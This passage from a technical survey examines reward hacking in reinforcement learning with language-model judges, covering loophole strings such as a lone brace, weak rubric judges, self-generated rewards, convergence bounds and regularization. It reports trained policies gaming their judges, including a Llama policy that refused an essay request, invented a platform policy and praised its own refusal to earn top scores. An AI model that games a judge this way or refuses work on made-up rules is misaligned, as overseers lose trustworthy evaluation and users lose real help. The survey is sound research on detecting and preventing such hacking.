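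where $N$ is the number of rollouts per step, $\hat p$ is the share of the starting policy's responses that use the loophole, and $f_+$ is the rate at which the judge accepts them. With 256 rollouts per step, a string that makes up 2 percent of responses and that the judge accepts 63 percent of the time earns about 3.2 rewards per step.

Lyu and colleagues tested this with seven real judges and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which they trained on mathematics problems for 300 steps. The model almost never wrote anything exploitable on its own (19 of 174,760 responses), so they first fine-tuned it on data containing 14 planted patterns, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". The policy went on to exploit a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern to take over was the one with the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the one the judge accepted most often in only six.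 The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers predicted exploitation worse than chance, partly because a single accuracy figure is the same for every pattern.

The two judges from the puzzle behaved as exposure predicts. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate than the original (97.9 percent against 93.3), but it accepted a single brace as an answer on 63 percent of problems, compared with 13 percent for the original. When training on hard problems started from the same three policies, the policies learned to exploit the fine-tuned judge every time and the original once. The earlier tests had hidden this difference by averaging over many meaningless symbols. Within one family of patterns, the acceptance rate for the string a policy writes can differ from the family's average by up to 67 percentage points.

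These runs also show how a fixed judge becomes less reliable as the policy changes. In several of them, a second pattern replaced the first, always one that the judge accepted more often. Once the first exploit fills most of a group, the group's average reward rises to that exploit's acceptance rate, so only a pattern with a higher acceptance rate earns a positive advantage. The policy therefore moves towards the strings on which the judge is most often wrong. However, the planted patterns sped this up, and without them no exploitation appeared within 300 steps.

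### Reasoning judges and the gold judge they fooled

Letting a judge reason before it gives a score usually makes it more accurate on a fixed test. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether it also makes a better reward. They used the scores of one strong model, gpt-oss-120b, as a stand-in for the true reward. This "gold" judge scored about 164,000 responses to general instructions on a scale of 0 to 9, and the researchers fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce the scores. Some of these smaller judges gave a score directly, while others reasoned first, having been trained to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and then trained further with reinforcement learning.

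Each small judge then supplied the reward for training Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B policies with up to 1,200 steps of GRPO. The gold judge, which took no part in training the policies, scored them on 1,000 new instructions. In the table's agreement column, 100 means perfect agreement.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with gold judge | Gold judge's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
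| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rise, then fall |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Rise, then fall |
| 4B, reasoning learned without imitation | 85.1 | Rise, then fall |
| 8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | Rise, then fall |
| 4B, reasoning learned by imitation | 85.9 | Keep rising |
| 8B, reasoning learned by imitation | 89.3 | Keep rising |

A judge's agreement with the gold judge on the fixed test did not predict whether the policy would exploit it. The 14B judge with rubrics had the highest agreement, and the policy still exploited it. Among judges without reasoning, larger ones delayed the exploitation and let the gold judge's scores peak higher, but none prevented it. An 8B judge that wrote about 1,000 tokens of reasoning before scoring produced better policies, by the gold judge's scores, than versions that wrote about 200 or 43.

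Reasoning judges look like a solution only if we go by these curves. The gold judge's scores climbed slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then shot up, so Liu and colleagues read the Llama policy's outputs. Asked for an essay of at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, the model refused, claiming that platform policy forbade writing text. It then added a line marking the end of the response, a note praising the refusal, and an invented platform policy that banned exactly this request. The gold judge gave this output a 9, and all of the roughly 100 outputs the researchers inspected followed the same strategy.

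The researchers had already instructed the gold judge to look for responses crafted to win a high score, and it still failed to detect the trick after they added more specific warnings. The outputs also did well on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark on which a different model, GPT-4.1, compares each response with a baseline model's. The Llama policy won 89.6 percent of creative-writing comparisons, close to the 92.4 percent won by OpenAI's o3, a much stronger model. A second Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compares two responses at a time, scored 90.8 percent on creative writing and 86.2 percent on difficult general prompts, where o3 scored 86.8 percent.

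The gold judge probably failed along with the judges trained to imitate it because a judge that copies another's reasoning also copies its weaknesses, so an exploit that works on the copy works on the original. Judges that learned to reason without imitation agreed with the gold judge almost as well, but the policies trained with them fooled only the judge used in training. GPT-4.1 had no part in training either kind of judge, though, so some of the weakness must be common to language-model judges in general.

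This experiment also shows a limit of checking a policy with a stronger judge than the one that trained it, as developers often do. The policy would have passed that check, but a person found the failure by reading the outputs.

### Weak and strong judges with the same rubrics

Rubrics give a judge narrower questions, which might leave less room for tricks like these. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared a weak rubric judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, in otherwise identical runs at Scale AI. The runs trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO to answer medical or scientific questions. Three more capable models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) served as a panel and scored the policy's responses against the same rubrics.

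Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues identified the criteria that the training judge now credited but had rejected at the previous check. They counted a new credit as wrong if all three panel members rejected it. The table compares the share of new credits that were wrong to the judge's agreement with the panel on the untrained model's responses.

| Domain | Judge | Agreement before training | Wrong share of new credits |
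|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | 83% | Rises from 39% to 65% |
| Science | Weak | 76% | Rises from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | Strong | 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Strong | 92% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, the weak medical judge wrongly credited only about 10 percent of all criteria. The much higher share among new credits matters for learning because those credits are where the policy gains reward. By the end, about two thirds of the medical progress counted by the weak judge was not recognized by any panel member. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise.

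HealthBench scores showed the same pattern. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended, at a score of 0.316.

The strong judge gave about a seventh as many wrong credits as the weaker judge, but its errors were of the same kinds and in nearly the same proportions. Both judges passed criteria with several parts when the response met only some of them, credited points that the response implied but never stated, and accepted claims that were on the right topic but were not the claim the criterion asked for. This suggests that a stronger judge has the same weaknesses but errs less often, and that a policy trained for longer, or a more capable one, might still exploit them.

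The weak judge's own scores gave no warning, since they kept rising to the end. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no second judge. They place the rubric $C$ in the policy's prompt, sample a response $y$, and compare how likely the policy finds that response with and without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{mean}\big[\,\ell(y \mid x) - \ell(y \mid x, C)\,\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. The gap is normally negative and moves towards zero as the policy learns to answer without the rubric the way it would if it could see it. With the weak judge, the gap stopped closing midway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores. The correlation between the gap and those scores was 0.91 or higher in each of the four main runs. Any two curves that mostly rise together will correlate strongly, so the similar timing is better evidence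 that the gap tracks the scores. Each configuration had only one run.

### A correct reading of a poor rubric

A judge that applies a rubric perfectly still rewards only what the rubric lists. Mahmoud and colleagues tested for this by having the panel compare answers from the medical policy trained with the strong judge with the untrained model's answers. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts when using the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent when judging overall quality without them.

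On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered conciseness by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85. The rubrics help explain these changes, because about 90 percent of their weight went to things a response should contain, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and under 9 percent to things it should avoid or get right. Rubric writers can list the facts that belong in an answer far more easily than the ways it can mislead or ramble. The policy therefore learned to write longer answers with more claims, including more false ones.

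The HealthBench gains may not reflect better answers overall. That benchmark also gives about three quarters of its weight to things a response should contain, so a policy that learns to include more will score better even if its answers get worse in other ways. Using the strong judge reduced the decline in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But in all four runs, judges without a rubric preferred the model as it was before training. Those judges were also language models, and Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that the errors of nine leading judges overlap so much that the nine judges amount to about two independent votes.

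The wording of a rubric can also steer a policy. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user who needs correcting. They searched for values such as empathy and supportiveness that a judge might turn into a preference for agreement, selected 20, and trained Llama 3.2 3B with rubrics that either emphasized or suppressed each one. After 1,000 steps of GRPO, policies trained with the emphasized versions agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than those trained with the suppressed versions. Randomly chosen values produced effects in both directions. The effect is small for values picked to produce it, but a more accurate judge would not remove it, because the judge was applying the rubric as written.

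Gupta and Joshi report that giving the rubric writer a reference answer raised the trained policies' HealthBench score from 32.0 to 35.9.

### When the policy supplies its own reward

Some methods do without a separate judge. With *majority voting*, the policy answers a question several times, and each rollout earns 1 if its final answer matches the most common one. With *self-certainty*, the reward is the policy's confidence in its own words, measured by how far its next-token distribution is from uniform, averaged over the response:

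$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(U \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

where $U$ gives every token the same probability and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the divergence between the two distributions. Such a reward moves with the policy by construction, so it can't become outdated in the way a fixed judge can. But it also contains no information that the policy lacks.

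He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show what this leads to. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy gives its majority answer. If each round of training fully optimizes the majority-vote reward, with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ towards the policy at the start of that round, the new probability $p'$ satisfies

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

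With $\beta = 1$, the probability of an answer that starts at 40 percent rises to 64, 83 and then 93 percent. A real training step moves it in the same direction, but less far. As long as the majority answer stays the same, the policy ends up giving it every time, whether or not it is right. He et al. call this *sharpening* and extend the result to self-certainty and related rewards.

Suppose a policy answers three problems correctly 70, 45 and 20 percent of the time, and the right answer is its most common one on only the first two. Its average accuracy is 45 percent. If training sharpens the policy until it always gives its most common answer, its accuracy on the three problems becomes 100, 100 and 0 percent, for an average of 67 percent. This gain requires no outside information, but it only matches what a majority vote would have achieved before training, and the policy can no longer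 solve the third problem even occasionally. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar case, in which majority-vote training lost 21.6 percent of problems and gained 0.7 percent while average accuracy held steady or rose.

The early gains can be large. Gupta and Joshi report that training with majority-vote rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9 to 40.2 percent on the AIME 2024 competition, though the model may have seen those problems in pretraining. At the start of training, only 37 percent of the majority answers were right, but 92 percent of the rewards were correct. This is because when the majority answer is wrong, most of the other answers are also wrong but rarely match it, so they correctly earn 0.

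Sharpening also occurs with a separate judge. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) trained small policies with judges of several sizes. In two settings it examined closely, the accuracy of sampled answers rose by 13 and 23 points, but the accuracy of the policy's most likely answer rose by only 0.4 and 3.5 points, both within the margin of error. The policy had mainly become more consistent. With the strongest judge, the accuracy of the most likely answer stayed flat, and with weaker judges it fell, in the worst case to 2 percent.

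### Small sets and large ones

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, using majority voting as the reward. At first the policy did as well as one trained with the true answers, but later its accuracy on three competition benchmarks fell while the reward kept rising. They also tuned the main settings for five self-generated rewards, and nearly every configuration eventually failed. The most stable one lasted about 1,000 steps.

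How a policy failed depended on the reward. Rewarding the probability of the whole response produced very short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty produced repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Policies trained with majority voting or self-certainty declined more gradually.

Sharpening alone would not cause such a complete failure. If each problem kept its original majority answer, the problems with a right majority would stay right. But in some models, the rollouts came to agree on wrong answers for almost every problem, making the rewards wrong too, so the majority answers must have changed during training. This probably happened because all problems share the same parameters, so the policy can learn a general way to make its rollouts agree that doesn't depend on the question.

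Results with small training sets fit this explanation. Over 600 steps, training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while training on 512 or more collapsed. With 32 problems, the policy moved about half as far from its starting point as with 512. He et al. suggest that a small set leads the policy to memorize a few answers without changing how it behaves elsewhere. This makes self-generated rewards fairly safe for *test-time training*, in which a developer trains a model on the questions it must answer. On one 40-question competition, accuracy rose and then stayed level.

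Yet they also chose 32 problems on which the majority was almost always wrong, and accuracy on other problems still improved. The policy wasn't learning the right answers from these problems. Like the gains from random rewards, the improvement may have come from more reliable use of abilities the model already had.

A policy can also learn to exploit a frozen reward. In an experiment Gupta and Joshi describe, the policy learned to exploit the self-certainty of a frozen copy by about step 100, while a version of the reward that updated with the policy lasted the full 150 steps. In longer runs from other experiments, the updating version collapsed too.

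### How far a little outside checking helps

*JURY-RL* (2026) keeps the majority vote to propose an answer, but the proof checker Lean decides whether that answer earns a reward. If Lean cannot confirm the answer, the method discards it and gives the rollouts substitute rewards that average zero, so an unproven majority is never reinforced. Lean has to check only one answer per group instead of every rollout. According to Gupta and Joshi, the resulting policy averaged 35.40 on nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 for one trained on the true answers. The check was imperfect because a model first has to translate each problem into Lean's formal language, and about 15 percent of the confirmed answers were wrong.

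Much weaker checks can help if the training method treats their results as evidence rather than proof. Gupta and Joshi cite a tool-based verifier for which only 25 to 39 percent of the answers it approved were correct. When its approvals added weight to some votes, the trained policies beat ordinary majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. When only approved answers could count, the policies did worse. In another study, obtaining correct labels for 20 percent of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random. Methods that stabilize training without an outside signal only delayed collapse.

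A policy can also judge its own answers on tasks where checking is much easier than solving. Experiments by He and colleagues tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The policy wrote a solution and then, in a separate call, judged whether it was right. At about step 200, the judgments became less accurate as the policy began to exploit them. Their accuracy then recovered, and the true success rate kept rising. An instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B improved from just over 60 percent to more than 80 percent. The base version learned with only one of the two judging prompts tested. Countdown is well suited to self-judging because checking a solution takes only a line of arithmetic. Developers most need a judge for tasks such as essays and medical answers, which have no comparably simple check.

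### What judge strength buys

A judge's accuracy can decide whether training helps at all. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments in which judges that were at most 81 percent accurate left the policy worse than it started, while judges that were at least 92 percent accurate improved it. Results with Scale AI's rubric judges split at about the same level of accuracy. Above that level, more accuracy helps less. One verifier far more accurate than a standard rule-based checker raised the trained policy's score by only 0.8 points.

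A judge's size is a poor guide to how easily it can be exploited. In tests that Gupta and Joshi describe, meaningless symbols and stock opening phrases fooled Llama-3-70B 80.6 percent of the time and Qwen2.5-72B 66.8 percent, compared with 14.6 percent for GPT-4o and 6.0 percent for OpenAI's o1. A policy that often wrote such responses could learn from even a 6 percent success rate.

A developer who finds an exploit can train the judge to reject it. In one set of experiments that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers searched for strings that fooled a judge and fine-tuned it on them. Over ten training runs, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42, and none of the collapses seen with the original judge recurred. But when the researchers repeated the search on the improved judges, they found new strings that worked 9 to 31 percent of the time. The repair covers the exploits that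 the search found, so a longer run or a different policy requires a new search that uses the policy's current responses.

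## What convergence can be guaranteed, and what regularization adds

Optimization theory can guarantee that a policy trained against a fixed judge eventually converges, and can estimate roughly how long this takes. The guarantee covers the judge's average score, so it applies to the true reward only under further assumptions about the judge's errors. Many developers also add *regularization*, a term or rule that restrains the policy during training, hoping to keep it where the judge is accurate. Researchers disagree about how well this works.

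### One bound for noise and bias

Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, cover noise and bias with a single bound. Let $F$ be the quantity that training should raise. Each gradient estimate is

$$\hat g = \nabla F + b + n$$

where the noise $n$ averages zero and has variance at most $\sigma^2$, and the bias $b$ is the error that averaging leaves behind. One part of the bias may shrink along with the true gradient, while another has a fixed size:

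$$\|b\|^2 \le m\,\|\nabla F\|^2 + \zeta^2, \qquad m < 1$$

They also assume that $F$ is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes at most $L$ times as much as the parameters do. If $F$ starts a distance $D$ below its maximum, then over $T$ sufficiently small steps of size $\gamma$, the squared length of the true gradient averages at most

$$\frac{1}{1-m}\left(\frac{2D}{T\gamma} + \gamma L \sigma^2 + \zeta^2\right)$$

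Here $F$ is the judge's average score. Judge noise adds no bias to this objective, so it only raises $\sigma^2$. With a step size proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, the bound falls in proportion to $\sigma/\sqrt{T}$. Doubling $\sigma^2$ therefore doubles the number of steps needed to reach the same bound, and halving the bound takes four times as many steps. The policy approaches a *stationary point*, where the gradient is zero.

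If $F$ is now the true reward and a judge makes random errors at the same rates on every prompt, the expected gradient without GRPO's division is $J$ times the true gradient. The bias is then $-(1-J)\nabla F$, so $m = (1-J)^2$ and $\zeta = 0$. The bound still goes to zero for any positive $J$, which agrees with the view that random errors only slow learning.

Systematic errors can make $\zeta$ positive. Training may then stall while the true gradient still has a squared length of $\zeta^2/(1-m)$, and Ajalloeian and Stich construct a case that reaches this limit. Smaller steps reduce the noise term but not this limit. *A Guide Through the Zoo of Biased SGD* (2023) also proves convergence only to a neighborhood, under weaker assumptions about the bias.

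A policy can stay in that neighborhood and still get steadily worse. In another of Ajalloeian and Stich's examples, a loss has its minimum at 0 and a slope of 1 everywhere to the right of 1. A constant bias of −2 makes the estimated slope −1 there, so an optimizer that starts to the right of 1 keeps moving right forever. The loss grows without limit, but the bound still holds because the norm of the true gradient never exceeds 1.

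### Conditions that language-model training breaks

A small gradient need not mean a good policy. If a policy chooses between a right and a wrong response and gives the right one with probability $g$, the gradient of its expected reward is $g(1-g)$. This equals 0.0099 whether the policy is right 99 percent of the time or 1 percent of the time. Stronger theorems exclude such cases by assuming the *Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition*, which requires the squared gradient to be at least proportional to the shortfall from the maximum expected reward. The two-response policy violates this condition near $g = 0$. When the condition holds, the shortfall shrinks exponentially until it reaches a floor set by the bias and the step size.

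Practical training departs from the theory in other ways. Nobody knows $L$ for a large language model, so developers can't check whether their steps are small enough. Runs often last only a few hundred steps, while the theorems describe what happens as $T$ grows. Reusing rollouts and clipping updates can introduce bias even when the judge is perfect.

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which changes the objective it optimizes. *SocialRL* (2026), which trains models for multi-turn social interaction, proves that the bias from using a finite group shrinks in proportion to $1/G$. In a large group, the update for each prompt has the direction of the ordinary policy gradient, but it is scaled by a factor that differs between prompts. With pass/fail verdicts and an acceptance rate of $q$, dividing the gradient of $q$ by $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$ gives the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt{q}$. GRPO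 therefore raises the average of this function over prompts, not the average acceptance rate. The two averages can have different stationary points when improving on one prompt makes the policy worse on another.

*TIC-GRPO* (2025) proves a convergence bound for GRPO with clipping, in which one term shrinks with the number of updates and another grows with the learning rate. Ge (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, proves that under mild conditions, dividing by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards speeds up convergence by adapting the step size to the local curvature of the objective. In Ge's experiments, the division helped a 1.5-billion-parameter model in the middle of training, when reward variances differed most between prompts, but made no statistically detectable difference at 7 billion parameters. Judge noise inflates the standard deviation, so it would probably make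 the adaptation less accurate.

### A judge that changes during training

The training objective changes when the judge does, which can happen because a provider updates a commercial model or because the developer retrains the judge on new responses. After a single change, training continues from the current policy towards the new objective, but if the judge keeps changing, the policy can at best track the objective with some lag.

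Suppose each training step closes 1 percent of the gap between the policy and the current judge's optimum, and the judge's change at each step moves that optimum by at most 0.001. The gap then levels off at no more than 0.001/0.01 = 0.1. If the judge changes ten times as fast, the bound rises to 1. For the gap to vanish, the judge must change ever more slowly relative to the policy. In the theory of *two-timescale* methods, this means that the ratio of the judge's step size to the policy's must go to zero.

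Another approach treats the difference between the current judge and its final version as a bias that varies over time. *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Biased Adaptive Stochastic Approximation* (2024) proves that two adaptive optimizers, Adagrad and RMSProp, approach a stationary point at a rate of

$$\frac{\log n}{\sqrt n} + b_n$$

where $b_n$ depends on the bias at step $n$. If the judge settles down, $b_n$ can go to zero. If it keeps changing, $b_n$ stays positive and the policy may never settle. Self-generated rewards such as majority voting are a difficult case for both approaches, because they change as fast as the policy does.

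If a fixed judge becomes less accurate on the policy's new responses, its average score is still a fixed objective, and the policy can converge on it while the true reward falls. Rad and colleagues' equation allows the error rates to change over time, with the sign of $J$ at each moment giving the direction of learning, but they tested only constant rates.

### How far the judge's score can be from the true reward

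Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the gap between a reward model's average score and the true reward. Let $w(x,y)$ be the probability of a prompt and response under the current policy, divided by their probability in the data used to train the reward model. The gap is at most

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[w^2]}\;\times\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(\hat r - r^*)^2]}$$

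where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score and both averages are over the original data. The second factor is the typical error on that data, and the first is how much the policy's changes can magnify it. The same reasoning applies to a fixed generative judge and the responses on which the developer tested it.

For example, suppose a judge is right on 99 percent of test responses, and the other 1 percent are bad responses that contain a certain phrase and receive a 1 instead of a 0. The root-mean-square error is then 0.1. If half of the policy's responses become bad responses with this phrase, the first factor is about 5 and the bound is about 0.5, which is also how much the judge overrates the policy. If all of them do, the bound and the overrating are both 1. The bound also requires that the policy never produce a response that had zero probability in the original data.

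### Where GRPO settles under a KL penalty

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works out where GRPO ends up with a KL penalty if every round fully optimizes the objective. The analysis assumes an exact pass/fail reward and no clipping. Let $g_n$ be the success rate after round $n$, $g_{\text{ref}}$ the success rate of the reference model (usually the starting policy), $\beta$ the weight of the penalty, and $\ell(g) = \log\frac{g}{1-g}$ the log-odds. Then

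$$\ell(g_n) = \ell(g_{\text{ref}}) + \frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{g_{n-1}(1-g_{n-1}) + \kappa}}$$

where $\kappa$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

If the reference model succeeds 20 percent of the time and $\beta$ is 1, the success rate goes to 75, 72 and 70 percent and settles at 68 percent. Mroueh proves that every such fixed point is above the reference success rate. There can be more than one, and in this example another lies close to 100 percent. The process settles near a fixed point $g^*$ if $\beta$ is greater than about

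$$\frac{|2g^* - 1|}{2\sqrt{g^*(1-g^*)}}$$

which is 0.39 here. It doesn't always settle. With $\beta = 5$ and a reference success rate of 0.1 percent, the formula gives 35 percent, then 0.15 percent, then 14 percent.

When Mroueh trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on grade-school mathematics with $\beta = 0.1$, the average success rate rose from 21 to 37.5 percent in one pass through the data. Success rates on some questions oscillated, as predicted. With full optimization, the formula predicts a success rate close to 100 percent after one round on almost any question that the model could sometimes answer. The analysis therefore predicts the direction of training better than its speed.

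The proof assumes only that the reward is 0 or 1, so with a judge that always gives the same response the same verdict, it guarantees a higher acceptance rate but not a higher success rate. The penalty keeps the accepted responses in their original proportions. If 20 percent of the reference model's responses are right and another 1 percent are wrong but accepted, about 95 percent will be right once nearly all of the trained model's responses are accepted. On a harder prompt, where only 0.1 percent are right and the same 1 percent are wrong but accepted, about 9 percent will be right. Real training may do worse, because a trick for getting wrong responses accepted can spread from hard prompts to easy ones.

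Without the penalty, nothing preserves these proportions. Rad and colleagues find that the correct approach with the highest initial probability eventually crowds out the other correct ones. By the same logic, a wrong approach that the judge always accepts could crowd out all the correct ones if it starts out more probable than any single one of them, even if the correct approaches are more probable in total.

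Random errors also change the endpoint when there is a KL penalty. Putting the gap in average advantage for a noisy judge, $J/s$, into Mroueh's formula gives

$$\ell(g_n) = \ell(g_{\text{ref}}) + \frac{J}{\beta s_{n-1}}$$

where $s_{n-1}$ is the standard deviation of the verdicts in the previous round. The table shows where this leads from a reference success rate of 20 percent, for judges that make both kinds of error equally often.

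| *J* | Final success rate, β = 1 | Final success rate, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | above 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 96% |
| 0.2 | 27% | 55% |
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| −0.2 | 14% | 5% |

Rad and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by adding a KL term to their equation. The policy settles at a balance point that is better than the reference model if $J$ is positive, equal to it if $J$ is zero, and worse if $J$ is negative. When the penalty is strong, the distance from the reference model is roughly proportional to $J/\beta$. Rad and colleagues' equation always has exactly one balance point, whereas Mroueh's can have several, because the penalty term in Rad and colleagues' equation has only one factor of $p(1-p)$. An ordinary gradient step would give that term two factors, like the reward term, and the balance points would then be those of the formula above.

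"Rate, not fate" therefore holds only without a KL penalty, and Rad and colleagues ran their experiments without one. With a penalty, a judge's random errors lower the final success rate no matter how long training lasts. Weakening the penalty mostly fixes this if $J$ is positive, but it also removes the protection it gives if $J$ is negative. With $\beta = 0.1$, the table's last row would show 0.4 percent.

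### Overoptimization and heavy-tailed errors

The usual argument for a KL penalty is that a reward is most accurate near the starting policy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton provided the best-known evidence in 2023, using a large reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the score from the smaller model used in training kept rising, while the true reward rose and then fell. They fitted the true reward as

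$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$, so a developer who knew $a$ and $b$ could stop there. This pattern, called *overoptimization*, has since reappeared with generative judges, including those that Liu and colleagues trained to imitate a stronger one.

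A KL penalty can fail even when it keeps the policy very close to its starting point. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows this for *heavy-tailed* errors, which take extreme values more often than under any exponential distribution. Suppose one response in 100 million scores at least 10,000 because of an error. A policy that writes such a response once in 1,000 attempts raises its average score by about 10 points with a KL divergence of only about 0.01. With an exponential tail, where a score above $t$ has probability $e^{-t}$, the same change would require a divergence of about 10. With heavy tails, the average score can grow without limit while the divergence goes to zero and the true reward doesn't improve.

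If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, weakening the penalty raises the true reward, and does so without limit if the true reward has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues tested two trained reward models and found scores mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences that one of the models scored too highly. Using the best one in 1 percent of responses would raise the average reward by only about 0.02 at a KL divergence of 13, a very small gain for that much divergence. However, they doubt that errors are independent of the true reward in practice.

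A judge that answers pass or fail, or rates from 1 to 10, avoids this failure because its scores are bounded. GRPO also limits extreme scores, because no advantage in a group of eight can exceed 2.65. But errors in graded scores can still distort the policy. With plain rewards, the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 0.05, this factor is 7 times as large for a response that the judge overrates by 0.1 as for an equally good response rated accurately, and 22,000 times as large for one overrated by 0.5.

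Developers disagree about whether to use the penalty. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) report in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the teams behind GLM-4.5 and OLMo 3 dropped it, while the Kimi K2 team kept it. They also note that the penalty slows training and, citing Gao and colleagues, that it may not improve performance.

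### Penalizing steep gradients

Ackermann and colleagues propose penalizing the length of the gradient instead of the distance from the reference model. They argue that exploits often sit on sharp peaks of the reward, where a small change to the response changes the score a lot. If the true reward varies smoothly, such a peak must be an error. Their method, *gradient regularization*, maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r]\big\|^2$$

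where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. At each step, the program computes the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it, and computes the gradient again on the same rollouts. The difference shows how to change the parameters to make the gradient shorter. This needs no extra judge calls.

An experiment tested this with a real AI judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was given the correct answer and rated each response from 1 to 5. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The table shows their accuracy on grade-school mathematics after training with rule-based rewards or the judge's ratings.

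| Regularization | Rules, 0.5B | Rules, 1.5B | AI judge, 0.5B | AI judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| None | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

These results help explain the disagreement about the KL penalty. It lowered accuracy when reliable rules supplied the reward, but prevented the larger policy's collapse when the judge did. Without regularization, the smaller policy learned to get undeserved rewards from the judge by adding extra brackets and invented tags, and the gradient norm grew as this began. Gradient regularization gave the best results in all four columns, though training with the judge still worked less well than training with the rules. The 0.5B results average three runs, while the others come from one run each. The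 team didn't tune the strength of either penalty for this task, so a different KL weight might narrow the gap with gradient regularization.

Gradient regularization can also partly replace a stronger judge. With the 0.5B policy, a 1.5B judge plus gradient regularization gave about the same accuracy as a 4B judge without it. On eight GH200 GPUs, the run with regularization took 84 minutes and the run with the larger judge took 88. The difference is under 5 percent, so the main finding is that the extra gradient computation added no more time than the larger judge did.

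Ackermann and colleagues also tried resetting the KL penalty's reference to the current policy at regular intervals. In theory, $k$ such resets lead to the same final policy as dividing $\beta$ by $k$ from the start. In a summarization task where a strong reward model stood in for the true reward, the two approaches reached similar training rewards, but resets gave a much higher true reward, a difference the theoretical result does not capture. A 1-billion-parameter Pythia model won 78.1 percent of comparisons when trained with resets, versus 62.2 percent with a fixed reference. The team attributes the gain to flatter solutions, since the gradient shrinks late in each interval.

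Their proof assumes continuous actions drawn from a normal distribution, which does not hold for a model that chooses words. They also acknowledge that the method could favor a flat but wrong solution. They know of no reward that causes this, but the arithmetic checker that accepted any response containing "Certainly" is a likely example. Once its rewards saturated, the gradient was zero, so a penalty on the gradient's length would have had no effect.

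### Testing each update before accepting it

Another way to stabilize training is to undo updates that make the policy worse. In *Stabilizing Policy Gradient Methods via Reward Profiling*, Ahmed, Bergou and colleagues (2025) sample new rollouts from the policy before and after each update, and keep the new policy only if its average reward is at least as high. Variants of the method also consider a mixture of the old and new parameters.

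To guarantee with probability $1-\delta$ that no accepted update in a run of $T$ steps lowers the expected reward by more than $2\epsilon$, each comparison needs

$$E \ge \frac{B^2}{2\epsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2T}{\delta}$$

rollouts from each policy, where $B$ is the largest possible reward. For rewards between 0 and 1, a run of 500 steps, 95 percent confidence and a tolerated loss of 0.02, that is about 49,500 rollouts per policy at every step. Ahmed and colleagues used five in most of their experiments. They also prove that the final policy's shortfall from the optimum shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many steps.

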